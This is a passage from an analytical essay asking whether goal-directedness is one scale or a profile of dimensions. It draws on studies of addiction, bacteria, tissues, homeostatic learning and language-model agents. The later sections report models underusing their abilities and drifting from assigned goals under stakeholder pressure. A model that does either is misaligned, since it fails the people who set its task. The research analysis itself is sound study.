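A defender of the single scale can say addiction is just the strong pursuit of a bad goal. On this view, the harm a drug does makes the goal bad without making the person any less goal-directed, just as a torpedo is no less goal-directed because it sinks a ship full of people.

If Hogarth is right, this reply largely succeeds. Suppose the profile includes only persistence, plasticity, planning and sensitivity to outcomes. On his theory, addiction raises persistence and leaves the others much as they were, so the person's new profile dominates the old one and they are more goal-directed than before. If the habit theory is right, persistence rises while sensitivity to outcomes falls, so neither profile dominates. Addiction is therefore a clear counterexample to the single scale only if researchers establish the habit theory, or if breadth of goals and reflective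 endorsement also belong in the profile.

There is a good case for including both the pursuit of the drug and the person's other goals in a profile of their agency. The reply describes only the pursuit of the drug, but the question was about the person, who may also want to keep a job, look after a child and stop using. An unwilling addict who enters treatment, gives their money to a friend and avoids certain streets is also pursuing abstinence. Measuring only the pursuit of the drug would count these efforts as errors.

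Suppose someone uses a drug on nine days out of ten and could abstain on any of them. MEG gives them a score of about 0.53 bits for the goal of using the drug. Because MEG gives the same score when a utility function changes sign, they also score 0.53 bits for the goal of avoiding it. Giving negative scores to behaviour that is worse than random could fix this, but then the person would count as pursuing abstinence less than someone who decided by coin toss. Neither version could distinguish the unwilling addict from the willing one.

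The strength of the pursuit also does little to predict what would change it. By the end of the puzzle experiment, the addiction-prone rats and the others were taking about the same amount of cocaine, so a score based on consumption would not have separated them. But they had differed on earlier tests of effort, punishment and persistence without the drug, and they later differed greatly in how much they worked for the light that had accompanied cocaine. When Singer and colleagues gave them free doses of cocaine instead, the two groups resumed pressing to a similar extent.

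This comes close to the best kind of evidence for the profile view, in which systems with equal scores later behave differently, as their profiles predict. But the study used only 15 rats. A defender of the single scale could also answer that consumption was the wrong score and that motivation would have ranked the rats correctly. A single measure of motivation would still have trouble explaining the response to free doses, because the more motivated rats did not respond significantly more than the less motivated ones.

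Human drinkers raise the same difficulty. Two people may be equally dependent on alcohol, but if only one drinks to cope, a bad mood is likely to increase that person's drinking more. Treating depression might then help the one who drinks to cope and do little for the other, even though both pursue alcohol equally strongly.

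## How the purposes of organisms and machines differ

A rat that has eaten its fill stops working for food. AlphaGo never gets enough of winning, and plays to win its thousandth game as it did its first. Lists of dimensions made for AI mostly omit such differences, since a dimension on which nearly every AI system scores zero doesn't help to compare AI systems. Five of them matter once organisms are included:

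- *Stake*: whether the system's survival depends on reaching its goals. A bacterium that finds no food eventually dies, while AlphaGo is unharmed by losing.
- *Origin*: whether the goals came from evolution, learning, a designer or a user.
- *Need*: whether the goals grow stronger and weaker with the system's internal state.
- *Competition*: how many goals compete at once.
- *Reach*: how much space and time the goals cover.

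The AI lists cover some of this indirectly. Dung gives credit for goals that no designer supplied, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity includes balancing several goals, and "scale", one of the six traits in the debate over power-seeking, is similar to reach. None of the lists includes stake or need.

The claim that organisms are directed at something is not very controversial. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), biologists disagree about what this directedness is, and some think it only reflects genetic instructions.

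### A bacterium and a person on the same measures

Lee and McShea applied their measures of persistence and plasticity to a person as well as to *E. coli*. They hid a heat source under a metal plate marked with a 17 by 9 grid, and the person searched for it by touch, moving one finger along the grid lines. Over 40 runs, the person first felt the heat about four grid units from the source on average. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within that distance, and between 0.09 and 0.26 further away, up to 12 units.

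| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a channel | about 0.04 | 0.71 or 0.50 |
| Person searching for heat | 0.09 to 0.48 | 0.18 |

At face value, the person is more persistent and the bacterium more plastic, so neither ranks higher on both measures. Lee and McShea warn against this comparison because the two experiments were so different. The bacteria had a gradient to follow along the whole channel, while the person felt nothing over most of the plate. The plasticity figures for bacteria include only those that reached the goal line during the recording. The grid also put the person at a disadvantage. A source three units across and four units up is five units away in a straight line but seven steps away along the grid, so even someone who knew where the source was would score only about 0.7.

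Lee and McShea calculated both plasticity values for the bacteria from the same recordings. They got 0.71 when they chose one line across the channel as the goal, then 0.50 when they chose another line at a higher concentration.

The persistence measure also fails to capture the value of a good search plan. A person who has not yet felt any heat and sweeps the plate row by row may move away from the source about as often as towards it. Their persistence would then be close to zero, the same as for random movement, even though the sweep is sure to find the source.

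Both measures assume that the system's tendencies stay the same during measurement. This is reasonable for AlphaGo, but not for an animal that eats during the experiment. Researchers could address this by measuring the same rat at several levels of hunger. The change in its scores would then measure need.

### The cognitive light cone

The biologist Michael Levin compares systems by the size of the goals they can pursue. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he describes a system's *cognitive light cone*, the events in space and time that the system can measure, model and try to influence. The term is adapted from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that it could affect or that could have affected it.

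The goals of *E. coli* extend only a very short way in space and time. The bacterium compares the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago, and in that time it swims about a tenth of a millimetre. A dog can care about what happens around its home today, but probably not about what will happen in the next town in a month. People can work for things that will happen on the other side of the world after they die.

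Levin also applies the idea to groups of cells. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg and colleagues in his laboratory disturbed the development of tadpoles' faces. Over the following months, misplaced jaws and gill arches moved along unusual paths to nearly normal positions. This is plasticity in a space of possible anatomies, and the goal, a normal face, is far larger than any one cell. Levin interprets cancer as a shrinking of the light cone, in which cells that lose electrical contact with their neighbours go back to pursuing goals on the scale of a single cell.

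Levin and Resnik (2025), in a later paper with the same main title, argue that claims about goals are hypotheses about the best way to interact with a system. This is their answer to the objection that tissue has goals only as a manner of speaking. If experimenters can repair a face by changing a signal that sets the target shape, without directing each cell, then describing the tissue as having a target has proved useful. They add that such descriptions should be testable and lead to discoveries, and that human goals must have developed gradually from those of single cells. Their view is close to Dennett's intentional stance but emphasizes control more than prediction. It has the same limitation, because a description can be very useful to an experimenter without establishing whose goal it is.

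Levin's approach goes beyond a single scale. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he writes that the right question about intelligence is "what kind and how much". The light cone itself has at least two measures, its reach in space and its reach in time. An albatross may search thousands of kilometres of ocean in a week, while a squirrel stores food for the winter within a small wood. The albatross's goals extend further in space but less far in time, so ranking the two animals would require deciding how many kilometres count as equal to a month.

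A chatbot can write a plan for the year 2100 without pursuing the plan's goal. To find out how far a language model's goals reach, we would have to see whether the system detects problems at that distance and changes what it does in response. Memory and tools can therefore extend a model's reach without changing what it knows about the future.

### Mistakes without a mind

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) look for a sign of goal-directedness that doesn't assume any particular mechanism. They think philosophers who require beliefs, desires or a genetic program are deciding in advance what biologists should find out. For example, some birds inherit their songs and others learn them, and a definition should not exclude either.

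The sign that an activity has a purpose is that it can go wrong. It can happen when it shouldn't, fail to happen when it should, or be too early, too late, too weak or too strong. Blood clotting meets this standard, although nobody thinks blood has desires. A clot that forms too slowly can let a person bleed to death, and one that forms in a healthy artery can block it.

Mistakes are possible because organisms rarely respond directly to the thing that matters. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injuries. They respond to a sequence of three amino acids, repeated along the protein collagen, which an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, meaning something distinct from the object or event that matters but reliably associated with it, which the organism can use to reach its goal. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence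 without an injury, and the platelets then clot by mistake. Animals also rely on markers when they stop eating. They respond to a full stomach and to hormones, because a meal takes hours to nourish the body and an animal that waited for nourishment would eat far too much.

The chemistry of a marker doesn't determine whether responding to it is correct. A very different molecule could start clotting just as well, and a slightly different one could fail to start it in time. Organisms can also learn new markers or revise old ones. The worm *C. elegans* approaches some harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but after a bad experience with them it avoids that smell.

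On this account, the *E. coli* in Lee and McShea's channel made a mistake if their goal was food, since they couldn't use the chemical they followed, but not if their goal was simply a higher concentration of it. We have to know their goal before we can recognise the mistake, so we can't use the mistake to discover their goal.

Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a related problem in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells persistently and effectively, so an account based on behaviour seems to imply that the system's goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the system has confused the markers of an infection with those of the body. This is the natural medical description, but it requires a reason for choosing that goal that is independent of the behaviour. They find one by starting from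 goals that obviously help keep an organism alive.

Some animals measure their performance against an internal standard before the behaviour can help them reproduce. A young zebra finch practises thousands of times to match its father's song, and its dopamine activity rises when an attempt comes closer to that song. This happens long before the song can help it find a mate. Birds building nests must also work to a standard before they know whether any chicks will survive.

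Machines seem to make similar mistakes. If someone puts a candle under a thermostat's sensor in a cold room, the heating goes off. The temperature at the sensor is a marker for the room's temperature, and the candle has made it misleading. But the cold is a failure for the people in the room. The self-maintenance argument below addresses whether it can also be a failure for the thermostat.

### Neurons that track progress

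Researchers have found both goal-directed behaviour in mice and a mechanism for it. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) trained mice to collect water at four places in a small maze, in a fixed, repeating order. The researchers repeatedly changed the four places but kept this structure, which the mice learned with experience. On their first round of a new task, experienced mice could head straight from the fourth place back to the first, although they had never made that trip for a reward.

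Most of the neurons the researchers recorded in the medial frontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked progress towards the next goal. One might fire soon after the mouse set off, another halfway and another close to arrival. The halfway neuron fired halfway through both short and long trips, even when the goals moved. Some neurons also fired at a fixed point in the sequence after a particular step, so together they carried information about the steps still to come.

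This is some of the best evidence that an animal can explicitly represent its pursuit of a goal. A thermostat also registers how far the temperature is from its setting, but it doesn't track progress as a share of a journey or apply the same pattern to new destinations. The result would also be hard to explain as a simple response to features of the scene, like that of the hunting spider *Portia*. The mice seem to have a good candidate for the inner feature Okasha looked for, a representation of the goal that helps to produce the behaviour.

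The finding doesn't establish everything Okasha asked for. The recordings show that neural activity correlates with progress, but researchers would have to alter the activity to find out whether the mouse depends on it. Tracking progress towards water is also different from representing the water's current value, since a mouse could go round the maze from habit and still track how far it had got. Letting the mice drink their fill before a test could separate the two. If they slowed down while their neural activity tracked progress as before, something else would have to represent the water's value.

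Not every goal-directed system needs such neurons. *E. coli* can climb a gradient without any record of how far it still has to go, so explicit representation is better treated as a separate dimension of goal-directedness than as a requirement for it.

### The argument from self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, require an agent to be distinct from its environment, to do something by itself there, and to do it according to a goal or norm. They trace the norm to the way living things keep themselves in existence. The resulting argument against goals in machines has six steps:

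1. A system has a goal only if it can succeed or fail.
2. The goal is its own only if the standard of success comes from the system itself, rather than from an observer, a designer or a user.
3. The standard comes from the system itself only if the system's continued existence depends on meeting it.
4. Organisms satisfy this condition, because they have to keep rebuilding the parts and processes that they consist of.
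5. Existing machines don't, because they stay in one piece whether or not they achieve anything.
6. Organisms therefore have goals of their own and existing machines do not.

*Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (Jaeger et al., 2024) gives another reason to think that better software won't help. An organism lives in a world with no fixed list of what matters, and its needs make some things relevant. An algorithm starts from a problem that somebody has already defined, including what counts as an input or a solution. The paper argues that an algorithm can solve the problem but can't make anything matter to itself.

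The first premise is close to Hill and colleagues' view and is hard to reject. The second is less clear because it could be about where a goal came from or whose interests it serves. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* emphasizes where the goal came from. An app that monitors someone's mental health may select how to encourage them to seek help, but its designers chose that aim. Popa applies this reasoning even to artificial life forms that could reproduce, since their offspring would exist because of a research project.

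But where a goal came from doesn't by itself settle whose goal it is. People bred sheepdogs to herd for human purposes, but a sheepdog that strains to get at the sheep surely wants to herd them. *E. coli* didn't choose its goals either. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that a bacterium has basic agency because it continuously adjusts to its environment in order to survive, while AI systems work within objectives set in advance. But evolution also set the bacterium's objectives in advance, and a language model with tools adjusts to the results it gets. The remaining difference is that the bacterium's own survival is at risk, which is the third premise.

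This premise has counterexamples. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a hunger striker may starve for a cause. Both seem to have goals of their own, even though their continued existence doesn't depend on reaching them. One could reply that the bee protects its colony, and Hill and colleagues allow for this, but then the self that the goal maintains is the colony, not the bee that has the goal. The hunger striker doesn't fit even this version, unless the cause counts as part of the self.

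Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, locate the standard in behaviour as well as in the body. An organism's goals and ways of acting depend on one another, and it fails when they stop working together. Their example is the A-not-B error. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy at one place, A, often reach for A again after watching someone hide it at B. The infant's life isn't in danger, but its reaching no longer serves its aim of getting the toy. This standard explains the finch and the hunger striker better than survival does. It also makes machines harder to exclude, because a robot with many connected skills could fail in the same way. Someone who would still exclude machines could answer that only the infant's skills belong to a living body, but that brings back the disputed premise.

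The fifth premise also needs care, because a company may withdraw a language model that does badly and keep a good one running. In a sense, then, a model's continued existence depends on how well it performs. But its owner decides whether to keep it running, and somebody else replaces the broken hardware. A robot that finds its own charger comes closer to maintaining itself, though it still doesn't rebuild its parts as a cell does. The argument therefore depends on how a system continues to exist, not merely on whether its performance affects that.

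### Replies from Butlin and Dung

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Patrick Butlin proposes that a system's standard of success can come from how it learns, without the system having to keep itself alive. A reinforcement-learning system learns which outputs affect its later inputs in ways that lead to reward, and its training keeps the outputs that help it do well over a whole episode. It can therefore succeed or fail at something that explains its behavior. By contrast, a system that only learns to label pictures correctly gets better at single answers and doesn't learn to bring about one situation in order to reach another.

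This is a good reply to the claim that machines can't have goals at all, but a weaker reply to the claim that they have no goals of their own, because a designer usually chooses the reward. Losing a game also makes no difference to AlphaGo after training ends, although the same might be true of an animal too old to learn.

Dung's requirement of neutrality about origins counts against Popa's argument more than against Barandiaran's. If two systems behaved alike and had the same internal organisation, it would be odd if one were an agent and the other weren't just because one evolved and the other was made in a laboratory. But Barandiaran's self-maintenance argument doesn't require evolution, since an artificial cell that rebuilt itself would qualify. To answer Barandiaran, Dung has to rely on his minimal standard, which requires only that ascribing a goal is useful. Someone who thinks it is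 a separate question whether a system's goals are its own can accept that standard and still deny that AlphaGo wants to win.

### An artificial agent with needs

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, note that a hungry rat prefers maze routes that lead to food, but prefers routes to water when it is thirsty. The rat's goal also affects which differences it needs to notice. Two routes equally likely to reach food are equivalent to a hungry rat, even if only one passes the water. Designers of artificial learners, by contrast, usually fix the reward in advance. Researchers could build an artificial agent that gets hungry to find out which differences between organisms and machines depend on being alive.

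Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, made reward depend on internal need. Each need has a level h and an ideal level h*. In a simple version of their model, the agent's overall drive is the sum of the squared gaps:

D = Σ (h* − h)²

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

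Suppose the ideal level of water is 10 and a sip adds 1. At a level of 4, a sip reduces the drive from 36 to 25, so it is worth 11. At a level of 9, a sip is worth only 1, and at 10 it is worth −1 because it takes the agent past the ideal level.

Competition between goals follows from the same formula. If water is at 4 and food at 7, with an ideal of 10 for both, a sip is worth 11 and a bite is worth 5, so the agent drinks. After three sips both levels are 7, so a sip and a bite are worth the same. We could describe this agent as having two goals that it pursues in turn, or one goal of keeping its body in balance, and we face the same choice when we count a rat's goals.

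Rewards that change with an agent's needs don't guarantee goal-directed control. Just after drinking its fill, an agent that relied on stored values would still overvalue a lever that delivers water, unless it had learned separate values for different levels of thirst. Need and goal-directed control are therefore different dimensions, even though inducing satiety is a standard way to test for goal-directed control in rats.

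Now suppose the program stops for good if its water level falls to 0. Butlin and Dung could say that it has gained needs and competing goals, but that it already had goals when its reward was fixed. A defender of the self-maintenance argument would say that nothing important has changed, because the water is only a number and the program stops at 0 only because someone wrote that rule, whereas an animal without water dies whatever rules anyone writes. If the programmer changed the rule so that the program stopped at 10, it would go on seeking water in the same way and cause itself to stop.

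That difference is real, but an animal's drives don't always serve its survival. Rats readily drink water sweetened with saccharin, which provides no energy, and some keep taking cocaine despite painful shocks. Evolution has generally tied drives to survival, as a careful programmer might, but the connection can break. A battery-powered robot narrows the gap further, since it stops when the charge runs out.

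The simulated agent has need without a real stake, while a self-driving car has the reverse. A collision with a lorry could destroy the car, but its efforts to avoid lorries don't vary with any internal need. Need is more useful for predicting behaviour because it changes what a system will do next. Stake matters more to people who think a goal belongs to a system only if it has something to lose.

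### Profiles of the five systems

The table below profiles the five systems. *Measured* means someone has observed or tested the property in that kind of system. *Inferred* means the entry is based on the system's known design, general knowledge of its behaviour or a related species. *Disputed* means researchers disagree about the answer or about what would count as evidence.

| Dimension | *E. coli* | Rat | Human | AlphaGo | Language model with tools |
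|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | about 0.04 in a channel (measured) | some seek cocaine despite shocks (measured) | 0.09 to 0.48 in the heat search (measured) | tries to win from every position (inferred) | incomplete in 2025 tests (measured) |
| Plasticity | 0.50 to 0.71 in a channel (measured) | solves new puzzles for a reward (measured) | 0.18 in the heat search (measured) | wins by many lines of play (measured) | can switch tools when one fails (inferred) |
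| Goal-directed control | none known (inferred) | present, but weaker after long training (measured) | present (measured) | looks ahead, but winning never loses its value (inferred) | unclear whether stated reasoning guides action (disputed) |
| Explicit goal representation | not needed (inferred) | probable, from neurons in mice (inferred) | present (inferred) | estimates its chance of winning (inferred) | in the instruction, but unclear inside the model (disputed) |
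| Stake | dies without food (measured) | dies without food (measured) | high for some goals (measured) | none (inferred) | only through its owner's decisions (disputed) |
| Origin of goals | evolution (inferred) | evolution and learning (measured) | evolution, learning and culture (inferred) | designers (inferred) | training and instructions, with ownership unclear (disputed) |
| Need | some change with food supply (inferred) | strong for food (measured) | strong for food (measured) | none (inferred) | no bodily needs (inferred) |
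| Competing goals | a few (inferred) | several (measured) | many (inferred) | one (inferred) | instructions and trained rules (inferred) |
| Reach | a few seconds, 0.1 mm (inferred) | its surroundings, for hours or days (inferred) | beyond a lifetime (inferred) | one board, one game (inferred) | one task, or longer with memory (disputed) |
| Reflective endorsement | none (inferred) | no good evidence (disputed) | present for some desires (measured) | none (inferred) | unclear whether its statements reflect endorsement (disputed) |

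We can test for dominance only on the rows where it makes sense to call one entry higher than another. This excludes the rows on origin and competing goals, because evolution isn't a higher or lower origin than design, and having more competing goals doesn't make a system more goal-directed. Even on the remaining rows, neither *E. coli* nor AlphaGo dominates the other, because only *E. coli* has a stake and only AlphaGo looks ahead.

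The measured entries also come from different tests, so numbers in different columns can't be compared directly. Rajcic and Søgaard would add that a goal-directedness score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. Their caveat applies most clearly to persistence and plasticity, which depend on the goal the experimenter chooses. Stake and need are easier to test without settling the exact goal. An experimenter can deprive a system of something and observe whether it breaks down and whether it then works harder to get that thing back.

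## What experiments show about language-model agents

Researchers can run a language model through the same task hundreds of times, change one sentence of its instructions and inspect its internal activity at every step. This makes language models well suited to testing whether the different signs of goal pursuit vary together.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Most earlier measures for AI don't separate these two cases. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, for example, Xu and Rivera call a policy goal-directed if it looks nearly optimal for many reward functions that give reward in only a few situations. A weak system that used all its ability could still score badly on such a measure.

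Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

Here *actual* is the model's average result, *random* is the average result of choosing actions at random, and *attainable* is the best average result the model's abilities allow. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and one that performs at chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

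The tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. On average, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but builds towers of only 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is about 0.67. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16 cm scores 1 if it does so, even though its towers are lower.

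There were four tasks:

- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible, and simply state the answer.
- *Plan and execute*: work out the same division and build it, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
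- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, such as estimating one block's height or building towers as instructed. To estimate how well an agent could perform with the same abilities, they then simulated one that made the same errors but always acted on its best estimate.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, although no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

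More able models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but when they also had to choose which towers to build, they did no better than the other models, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

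### Is this one trait?

The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two further tests gave a similar order. In one, a tower of blocks fell down partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The Gemini models did not fit the order on this test. The other test counted how many times a model measured a block when it could stop at any time, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash did not fit the order. This agreement favours the single-scale view because it suggests that some models generally use more of their ability on a task than others.

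The tests overlap, however. All of them take place in the same world of blocks, and the combined task contains the steps of the other three. The researchers also use the separate ability tests to calculate several scores, so if they underestimate how many arrangements a model can think of, its score rises on three tasks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the trait firmly would take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

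Counting measurements has the same weakness as counting a rat's lever presses. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so a high count could reflect either diligence or repetition. Everitt and colleagues used the median to reduce the effect of these loops. Much less of the agreement remained with the mean.

A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Such a model might be pursuing brevity very effectively, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt, just as a score for drug-seeking leaves out a person's attempts to stop.

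Even perfect agreement between the tasks would show only that using one's abilities fully is a single trait, which would support a narrow scale. This trait is largely separate from the abilities themselves, and the tests didn't cover autonomy, reach or reflective endorsement, so it would be just one more entry in an agency profile.

### A model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in more depth. The model saw a text map of a square grid with walls and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

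The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 67% in full mazes. Mirroring or rotating the map, swapping its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal kept the grids equally difficult and had no statistically significant effect on how well the model did. This is a form of plasticity, since the model reached its goal about as well from altered starting points.

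The model could also reach a goal that required an intermediate step. When a locked door blocked the path, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. On another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, which is a clear bias towards it if the model would otherwise have had no preference between the paths.

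The model therefore pursued its assigned goal reliably but was also drawn to a key that didn't help it reach that goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It succeeded slightly less often with the key on one of the two paths (71%) than without the key (76%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

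A single score for navigation would miss such differences. Lassiter and Bent describe a standard one, which gives each run

S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

and averages the results. Here S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path that the agent took. An agent that always reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. An agent that takes the shortest path but gives up on half its runs also scores 0.5. Someone choosing an agent to search for survivors would want to know which of the two they had.

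### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard's probes were trained on the weights. A probe could identify the contents of about 70 to 76% of the squares from activations before the model started to reason. Its best guess of the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. It located walls less accurately. Only a non-linear probe worked well. A linear one identified 39% of squares on grids where the non-linear probe identified 76%.

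After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy in decoding the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while their accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The model's plans were harder to decode further ahead. Longer plans were easiest to decode before reasoning, but even then a probe correctly predicted all of the next five moves only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

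The researchers used the decoded maps to investigate why the model made mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe decoded from the model. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues draw the same distinction between ability and effort, but here the evidence comes from inside the model.

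But the 58% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two of the four possible moves often bring an agent closer to its goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded maps (about 87% compared with 83%), so the probes evidently missed some of the information the model used. The fit improved when the researchers considered several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as right.

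Okasha asks for an inner representation of the goal that helps to produce the behaviour. These probes show the representation, but not that it helps to produce the behaviour. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. The information is in the model, but it's unclear whether the model uses the copy that the probes read to choose its moves.

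It is also unclear whether the probe detected the model's goal or only the letter that marks the goal square on the map. A model could represent the letter's position without having it as a goal. To test this, one could keep the map the same and tell the model to avoid that square. If the probe located the square just as easily, it would be detecting the letter's position rather than the model's goal.

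### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that misses its target may be pursuing something else, or it may be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these by running a model on the same question many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

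Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance across runs.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. But this doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model that happens to be unsure on one run may both think for longer and give a less predictable answer. When the researchers instead allowed the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that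 length alone is not the cause.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the right point on average, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

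The coherence argument implies that more capable systems should work against themselves less. These results contradict that less directly than they seem to, because error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model's error consists of 6 units from bias and 4 from variance, and a large model's consists of 1 and 2. The large model is less erratic, but variance makes up 67% of its error, compared with 40% for the small model. So a model that rarely fails can be very steady overall and still score high for incoherence.

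A model can be biased without pursuing a wrong goal. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, for example, it may have learned something false. Variance doesn't rule out a goal either. On the open-ended safety questions, which had no single correct answer, the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied, and an agent with one firm aim could express it in many ways.

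Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with a clear correct answer, where they think developers had trained models toward roughly the right thing. They add that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main kind of error as models improve.

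### Drifting away from a goal

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually lose it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and stakeholder emails that pushed them towards a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no direct instruction to switch.

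Drift is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. With instructions that simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to maximise profit. The models therefore drifted much further from profit towards lower emissions than the other way round.

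Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. With these instructions, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the short units of text that models process. The instructions made a larger relative difference to the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, than to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. How firmly a model keeps to a goal therefore depends on the wording of its instructions as well as on the model, so one score can't represent its behavior both with and without the added wording.

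In another part of the experiment, which resembles the tests of habit in rats, the model was instructed to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, and then to return to that goal. Separate scores measured two failures: buying the wrong stocks and failing to sell the ones left over from the earlier phase. The longer the model had pursued profit, the more it drifted afterwards. Drift also increased with the model's tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. Like an overtrained rat, a model can persist in behavior that no longer serves its goal. But the rat has learned a lasting habit, while the model's weights haven't changed, so a new conversation would remove the pattern.

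Some of the drift may be reasonable. A real portfolio manager whose clients kept writing that they cared about emissions might be right to take that into account. The score also treats any movement towards the goal as 0. If chance made the share rise by 0.1 in half the runs and fall by 0.1 in the other half, the average drift would be 0.05 even though the average share hadn't changed. This can't explain scores as high as 0.93, but it makes very small ones hard to interpret.

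Only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku were tested in both experiments, and two models are too few to show whether the models that use their abilities most fully also drift least. All the models in the drift study date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how firmly current agents keep to their goals.

### Two time horizons for one model

Even the length of task that a model can complete depends on the success rate required. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 16 hours or more as the length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the length for an 80% success rate was only about 3 hours.

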